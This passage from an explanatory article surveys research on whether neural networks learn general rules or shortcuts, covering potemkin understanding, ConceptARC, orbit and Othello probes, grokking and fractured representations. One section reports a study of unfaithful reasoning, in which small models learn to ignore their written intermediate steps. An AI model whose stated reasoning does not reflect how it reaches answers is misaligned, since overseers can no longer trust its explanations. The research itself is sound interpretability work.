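However, Shaib and colleagues could not inspect all the training data, so they counted an instruction as familiar if the model answered correctly with its exact wording. The other group therefore contains cases the model had already failed, and it would probably do worse on close variants of those too, whatever caused the original failures. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because they could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on this collection. They did not test reasoning models.

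### Defining a concept and applying it

Researchers can also ask for the same knowledge in a different form, rather than just changing the wording. Someone who can explain a concept can usually recognise an example of it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether this holds for seven models across 32 concepts. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time, but often failed when they had to classify examples, produce one or edit one to fit the concept. The title refers to the Potemkin villages of Russian legend, which were only façades.

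The main measure is the *potemkin rate*, the share of questions a model gets wrong when asked to use a concept it has defined correctly. It exposes a weakness in ordinary exams. A correct definition is good evidence that a person understands a concept, because that person has probably not memorised thousands of textbooks, but it is weaker evidence for a language model, which may have seen the definition many times.

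Because nearly all the definitions were correct, the potemkin rate adds little to a count of errors. Suppose a model gets 30% of the use questions wrong overall. Its potemkin rate would be about 26% if it failed every question about the 5.8% of concepts it had defined wrongly, and about 32% if it failed none of them. A high rate shows that the model is much better at defining concepts than at using them, but it doesn't show why. The model may have a superficial rule for the concept, or it may understand the concept and make mistakes when applying it. People also misapply concepts they can define, so interpreting the rate requires human scores on the same questions.

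In a further analysis, the researchers required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. The model then counted as understanding the concept if it answered ten more questions correctly. A lucky or memorised definition therefore matters less, but ten right answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model that gets each question right 95% of the time would meet it only about 60% of the time, and one at 90% only about 35%.

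### Whether a stated rule is the rule in use

Some researchers ask models to state the rule they used. In 2025, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues did this with ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles in the style of Chollet's ARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 basic concepts, such as inside versus outside and same versus different.

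When reasoning models received the grids as text, the best matched or exceeded human accuracy. But the rules they stated described the intended concept considerably less often than people's rules did, and often relied on surface features instead. In text form, for example, each colour is a number, so a rule about which number is larger might fit all the examples in a puzzle about size or position. When the models received the grids as images, their accuracy fell sharply, but many of their rules still described the intended concept, often even when they drew the wrong grid. Accuracy alone would therefore overestimate how well the models grasped the concepts from text and underestimate how well they grasped them from images.

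This method assumes that the stated rule is the one that produced the answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied when a model's answer does not follow from its written reasoning. They trained small language models to do two-step arithmetic modulo 97, in which −1 becomes 96. In a typical example, 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, the model is given the problem, writes the intermediate step and then gives the answer.

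The researchers changed the step to test whether the network uses it. If they replace 18 with 50, a network that uses the step will answer 50 − 19 = 31, while one that works directly from the problem will still answer 96. The two networks would produce identical text on unchanged examples.

Wang and colleagues found that errors planted in the training data affected which rule the network learned. With no errors, calculating the answer from the written step and calculating it directly from the problem both fitted every example, and the network learned to use the step. They attribute this to simplicity bias, which favoured the intended rule here because going from the step to the answer takes one operation and going from the problem takes two. When they made the direct calculation harder by adding another operation, networks kept using the step despite more errors in it.

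Once errors in the step became common enough, the network stopped relying on it. In one experiment, 1% of the problems and 10% of the steps contained an error, so following the step would give the recorded answer about 90% of the time, and calculating directly from the problem would give it about 99%. The network first learned to follow the step, then for a while was very uncertain whenever the problem and the step did not match, and finally learned to ignore the step. When the error rates were reversed, it kept following the step.

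A network that ignores the step calculates the answer directly, which is a valid rule and not necessarily a shortcut. But its written reasoning no longer explains its answer. Similarly, a reasoning model might state a superficial rule for a ConceptARC puzzle while using a better one, or the reverse. Researchers could check by editing the stated rule and seeing whether the model's grid changes to match. The arithmetic experiments used very small networks and only next-token training, so they don't show how often this mismatch occurs in large models after reward training.

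ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in the ARC series, measures behaviour instead of explanations. It is a set of small games without instructions. The player has to try actions, work out what they do, discover the goal and reach it, and the score compares the number of actions this takes with the number people need. The games have no question wording that could contain a cue, and the player can run its own experiments, which a fixed puzzle does not allow. A poor score would still be hard to interpret, since a model could have misunderstood the rules or explored inefficiently.

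### What makes an altered question a fair test

An altered question tests for a shortcut only if the intended rule still gives a clear answer and the difficulty stays roughly the same, so people should answer the altered questions too. Golikov and colleagues similarly required that their changes preserve all the mathematical information, that a program be able to reverse them, and that a person with pen and paper be able to reverse them without becoming worse at the problem. However, an alteration that people can easily undo can still be very hard for a language model.

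A test that adds irrelevant clauses to questions also needs to add relevant ones, because otherwise a model could pass by ignoring every added clause. Contrast sets include edits that change the right answer for much the same reason. For example, another version of the kiwi problem could say that Oliver throws away five of Sunday's kiwis because they are rotten.

| Rule | Five kiwis are small (answer 190) | Oliver throws five away (answer 185) |
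|---|---|---|
| Subtract any number in an added clause | fails | passes |
| Ignore any added clause | passes | fails |
| Work out whether the clause affects the count | passes | passes |

Wrong answers also help identify the model's mistake. An answer of 185 to the first question suggests that the model subtracted the small kiwis, while 180 suggests an arithmetic error.

Researchers should also compare each question with its own altered version. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 originals right and 81 of the altered versions. If these were two unrelated sets of questions, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. But suppose the questions are paired, and 12 went from right to wrong while only 3 went from wrong to right. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. Pairing gives a more sensitive test with the same number of questions,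 and it shows which 12 to examine for a common cue.

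## Whether accurate predictors represent the process behind the data

Altered questions can reveal a model's mistakes but rarely what it has learned in place of the rule. Simulated solar systems and board games are more informative because researchers know exactly which process produced the data and can check whether a network has learned it.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems under Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that they account for all the variation. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of predicting that the planets stay still.

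The network did much worse when the researchers trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law all five times.

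The search probably returns such strange formulas when no simple law fits. They are good evidence that the network did not apply Newton's law, but weak evidence that it contained five other laws.

The network had enough information to apply Newton's law in this test, even though an orbit doesn't reveal a planet's mass. A planet accelerates towards its sun at GM/r², where G is a constant, M is the sun's mass and r is the distance between them, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow the same path. But the extra training included two measured forces from each solar system in the test, so the network only had to scale those forces according to the change in distance. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths depend on both masses. Its predictions again implied a wrong law, with force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

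Three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) failed a small version of the test. For each solar system, they received a planet's path and ten of its 450 force values, and had to predict the other 440. Their training texts surely included Newton's law, but the prompt did not describe the values as forces, so the models may not have identified which law to apply.

### Respecting and distinguishing states

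Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*, which measures how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task. They applied it to several systems, including the game of Othello, in which two players place discs on a 64-square board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The networks trained on lists of moves and never received the board itself.

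The researchers gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1. They trained a network further on 100 lists of moves, labelled according to the positions they led to, and recorded which labels it then predicted for other lists. They repeated this with 100 different labellings and calculated two measures:

respecting state = P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )

distinguishing state = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

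Here x and x′ are two lists of moves, φ(x) is the position x leads to, and m(x) is the label the network predicts after the extra training. Because the labels are random, even an ideal learner would give two different positions the same label half the time. The researchers therefore rescaled the results so that 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative.

The table compares a transformer trained on 20 million games with an identical one that started from random parameters. The last two columns give accuracy on further tasks that depend on the position.

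| Transformer | Respecting state | Distinguishing state | Which colour has more discs | Which half of the board has more black discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% | 85.5% |
| Trained on Othello games | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% | 96.5% |

The trained network's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, yet training on games did not improve either probe score. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks do not use the board as a basis for learning new tasks. This conclusion looks too strong, because training on games greatly improved accuracy on tasks about the board (last two columns). The network had evidently learned something about positions, even if 100 randomly labelled examples were not enough to make it generalise by position. The probe also used only openings of up to ten moves, so the scores might differ later in the game.

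The networks may have learned something closer to a list of legal moves. The transformer's distinguishing score was 0.625 for pairs of positions with different legal moves, but only 0.458 for pairs with the same ones. When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained errors that left the set of legal moves unchanged. Predicting the next move requires only that set. If a disc's colour doesn't affect which moves are legal now, the network can ignore it until it matters, then work it out from the moves already played.

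A sliding-tile puzzle gives a simpler example of a network that treats the same state differently depending on how it was reached. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle. Each training text listed a scrambled board, followed by the moves that put its tiles in order. The model solved 99.9% of new random boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board that was already solved, it made several moves and then tried an impossible one, even though it had correctly stopped at that same board at the end of every successful solution. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so the training texts almost never began with an easy board.

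### Ellipses and forces

*From Kepler to Newton* attributes the failure with orbits to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own token. A network starts with a random list of numbers for each token, so neighbouring intervals are at first as unrelated as distant ones. After training, the best linear prediction of position from these lists had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Such distortion would make it hard for a network to calculate the distance r, let alone 1/r².

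To see whether more scale would repair the map, the researchers trained small transformers on waves in one dimension. The error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^−1.15 × V^1.33,

where D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of intervals. Doubling the data divides the error by about 2.2, while doubling the number of intervals multiplies it by about 2.5. Giving each token a longer list of numbers hardly helped once the list had about eight. With 7,000 intervals, improvement slowed markedly as the data approached 100 million tokens, and lists of 768 numbers were no better than lists of 32. Reducing the number of intervals to 128 improved the map dramatically.

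Networks can also receive coordinates as ordinary numbers, so they don't need to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well than tokens. One reason is that small errors accumulate when a network predicts from its own predictions, and the simulated planets often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. *From Kepler to Newton* solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for errors. With well-chosen settings, continuous coordinates then gave better predictions than tokens at every amount of data tested.

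These networks still did not settle on Newton's method. When they could use the last 100 positions, linear probes could read the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse from their internal state almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When they could use only the last two positions, the force became readable with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with only about 0.9. The reason is that the next position is roughly

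r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration. The two positions supply the first two terms, so the network still has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the sun's pull.

The result does not show that the network learned gravitation in general. Every sun in this experiment had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the suns had different masses, and two positions are not enough to distinguish those masses. The evidence is also limited because it comes from probes, which can detect information that a network doesn't use.

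Even so, the experiments are evidence against relying on scale alone in this setting. Adding more data improved the map by smaller and smaller amounts, and larger token representations barely helped. Networks with a longer context also made better predictions, so a developer who chose the most accurate network would get one that represents ellipses instead of forces. A general-purpose transformer could represent forces, but only after the researchers changed the form of the data and limited the context to two positions. They chose two because they already knew that Newton's equations need only the current and previous positions.

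### The board inside an Othello network

Other researchers have looked for representations of the board inside Othello networks. The best-known of these networks is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues built in 2022. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes it as an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million games.

According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), Li and colleagues could identify the state of a square with 88% to 98% accuracy using nonlinear probes, but only 76% to 79% using linear ones. Linear probes reached 99% when researchers labelled the discs "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player to move, instead of black or white. This coding suits the game because the rule for turning over discs is the same for both players.

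The list of moves shows where each player has placed a disc, so a probe could get many squares right by assuming that no disc ever changed colour. *How High Is 0.6?* found that the linear probe closed 92% of the gap between the score from this assumption and a perfect score, so the network must also represent the effects of turning discs over.

Editing the internal board gives better evidence that the network uses it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that when researchers edited the network's internal state to flip a disc, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites evidence that such boards appear even in single-layer transformers and become clearer in deeper ones.

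*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits Othello-GPT with a hidden model of both the board and the rules. The evidence for the board model is good, but the network may not apply the rules in a general form. In 2024, another group examined how the network works out the state of the board and found what looked like a large collection of local rules. For example, one unit responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the internal board towards "theirs" for B4, C4 and D4, but does not respond to the same arrangement elsewhere. The unit also sometimes marks discs wrongly, and later layers have to correct the result.

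The group found similar specialisation in how the network chooses legal moves. Othello has 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a particular move legal. For about three quarters of them, a unit in the middle layers responds almost perfectly to a set of arrangements that all allow the same move. But switching off such units lowered the probability of the move by only about 1.5% on average, so no single unit contributed much. The group could not rule out that the network also contained a single general procedure.

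A person would follow the game by updating the board after every move. Each update depends on the previous one, and a game can last 60 moves, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers for sequential steps. Applying many local rules at once may be the best method available to such a network.

### A compact rule for clock arithmetic

Some networks learn a general procedure, often long after they have memorized their training examples. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that learned division modulo 97. It solved its training problems within 1,000 steps but got almost none of the held-out problems right for tens of thousands of steps. It reached 99% accuracy on them after about 79,000 steps.

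The network that learned addition modulo 113 by rotating around a circle also improved after a delay. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out its procedure, which has three steps:

1. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It does the same for b.
2. It combines these values to represent the angle of the sum, for example with cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
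3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of full turns. Here this happens when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the highest score. For 55 + 71, the right answer is 13, because the sum is 126 and subtracting 13 leaves 113.

With only one value of k, other answers would score almost as high as the right one, so the network adds up the scores for several values. The table shows this for 55 + 71 with three values of k chosen for the example.

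| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 25 | k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.18 | −0.61 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.99 | −0.52 | 0.93 | 1.40 |

The same procedure works for all 12,769 sums, including those not used in training. The scores depend only on the total, so 55 + 71 and 60 + 66 get the same scores.

Although accuracy rises suddenly, Nanda and colleagues found that the structure behind it develops gradually. They also suggest that the network later removes the circuits that stored memorised sums. Whether grokking happens depends on details such as the penalty on large parameters and the amount of data. Results from a small network trained on one task therefore don't show how often a large language model replaces memorised answers with a compact rule.

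### Addition from partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that large language models seem to do arithmetic by relying on many partial rules. For example, a unit may respond when one of the numbers falls within a certain range, and raise the scores of the answers that fit.

Together, such rules can give the right answer even if none of them calculates it. Suppose that for 47 + 38, one unit adds a point to every answer from 80 to 89 and another adds a point to every answer that ends in 5. Only 85 gets both points. If the model lacks a suitable unit for some pair of numbers, it may fail on that pair while solving similar ones.

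Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rule with a heuristic. The mechanism that finds the last digit, 5, follows a general rule of arithmetic, because the last digit of a sum always depends only on the last digits of the numbers added. The heuristic is a rough estimate of the sum, about 92. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so this method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

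### The fractured representation hypothesis

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, regard such collections of partial rules as a sign of a general problem with ordinary training. They hypothesise that this training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. A representation is fractured when separate parts of the network handle what should be one idea, such as addition, and entangled when abilities that should be independent interfere with each other.

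Kumar and colleagues' main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would produce the next generation. A small network drew each picture by converting the coordinates of every pixel into a colour. They took the network that drew a skull and used gradient descent to train a second network of the same design to draw the same skull.

The two networks produced practically identical pictures but were very different inside. In the bred network, many units formed symmetrical patterns from the early layers onwards, and changing a single weight could widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the final layer, and changing weights distorted the skull haphazardly. The researchers also checked combinations of units, in case order was spread across several units, and still found fracture.

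The two networks give practically the same colour for every pixel, so neither uses a shortcut in the sense of a rule that fails on shifted tests. However, changing or retraining them has different effects. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this in causal terms, as two representations that agree on observed data but disagree under intervention.

The skull example is a limited analogy for what happens in a language model. The trained network learned from a single picture, which contained no information about how skulls vary. The bred network inherited its symmetry from earlier pictures, which people had chosen long before any picture looked like a skull.

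For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely partly on inconsistent answers as evidence. GPT-3 correctly added pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total every time for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They accept that more data may have unified its methods of counting, but the model may instead have learned more separate cases, and correct answers alone cannot show which happened.

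"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" predicts that fractured representations will do the most harm at the frontiers of knowledge, where data are scarce. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are evidence against a strong version of this prediction, although those systems also used reward training, search and proof checkers.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks under certain conditions. When the researchers kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network but retrained its weights from random values, many of its units formed symmetrical patterns. They also repeatedly removed units whose patterns nearly duplicated others and retrained the rest, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its patterns clearer. Other methods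 of shrinking a network to the same size did not have this effect.

Order also depended on the network's depth. Do and colleagues measured order by the share of weights they could alter while an image model still recognised the object. This share peaked at a particular number of layers, which differed from picture to picture. The measure is rough because it also counts weights that hardly affect the picture.

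Sheppard and colleagues tried to encourage order directly. Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had helped propose the fractured representation hypothesis. They trained a second network to compress the first network's internal activity into a few numbers and reconstruct it. The first network then minimised

L_task + λL_reconstruction,

where L_task is its usual loss, L_reconstruction is the error in the reconstruction, and λ sets how much that error counts. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this penalises irregular ones. The researchers rescale the activity before compressing it, so the network cannot reduce the penalty just by making its activity weaker.

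With this penalty, networks drew the Picbreeder butterfly using visibly more regular patterns. In division modulo 97, the median network grokked in about 12 times fewer steps than with a penalty on large parameters alone. Each step takes more computation because the penalty requires running and training a second network. But the result suggests that a different training signal can lead to a general rule in far fewer steps, without more data or a larger main network. It is not yet known whether this also works for language, where the underlying patterns are much less regular than in modular arithmetic.

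### Between a rule and a collection of heuristics

The models in these findings fall somewhere between following a general rule and relying on heuristics. Othello-GPT represents the actual state of the board but seems to work it out using local rules. When adding numbers, Claude combines a general rule for the last digit with an estimate of the total.

A collection of local rules can also be equivalent to a general one. Any Othello program has to check many squares for legal moves, and a network might use separate units to make the same check at each square. These units together implement the general rule if they cover every square and every direction, but if they cover only common arrangements, they are heuristics that will sometimes fail.

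Othello-GPT appears to have such gaps. *How High Is 0.6?* found that it predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions overall, but in 98.67% of positions after a pass, which happens when a player has no legal move. The list of moves doesn't mark passes, but the rules and the board are enough to infer them. The error rate after a pass was therefore more than 20 times the overall rate, although a program following the rules would handle this unusual situation perfectly.

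Even when the parts cover every case, a compact rule is easier to adapt to a change. A complete table of sums modulo 113 would need thousands of new entries to handle sums modulo 127, while the method based on angles would mainly need a new value of w. Similarly, a network that fits ellipses can predict a lone planet's path very well, but it would have to learn a different method if a second star came close. A network that calculates forces could add the second star's pull.

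Researchers could test Othello networks by training them further on games with a different starting position and counting how many of these games they need before they play legally. A network whose local rules cover the whole board should need few, because the rules for turning over discs have not changed, while one whose rules cover only familiar arrangements should need many more.
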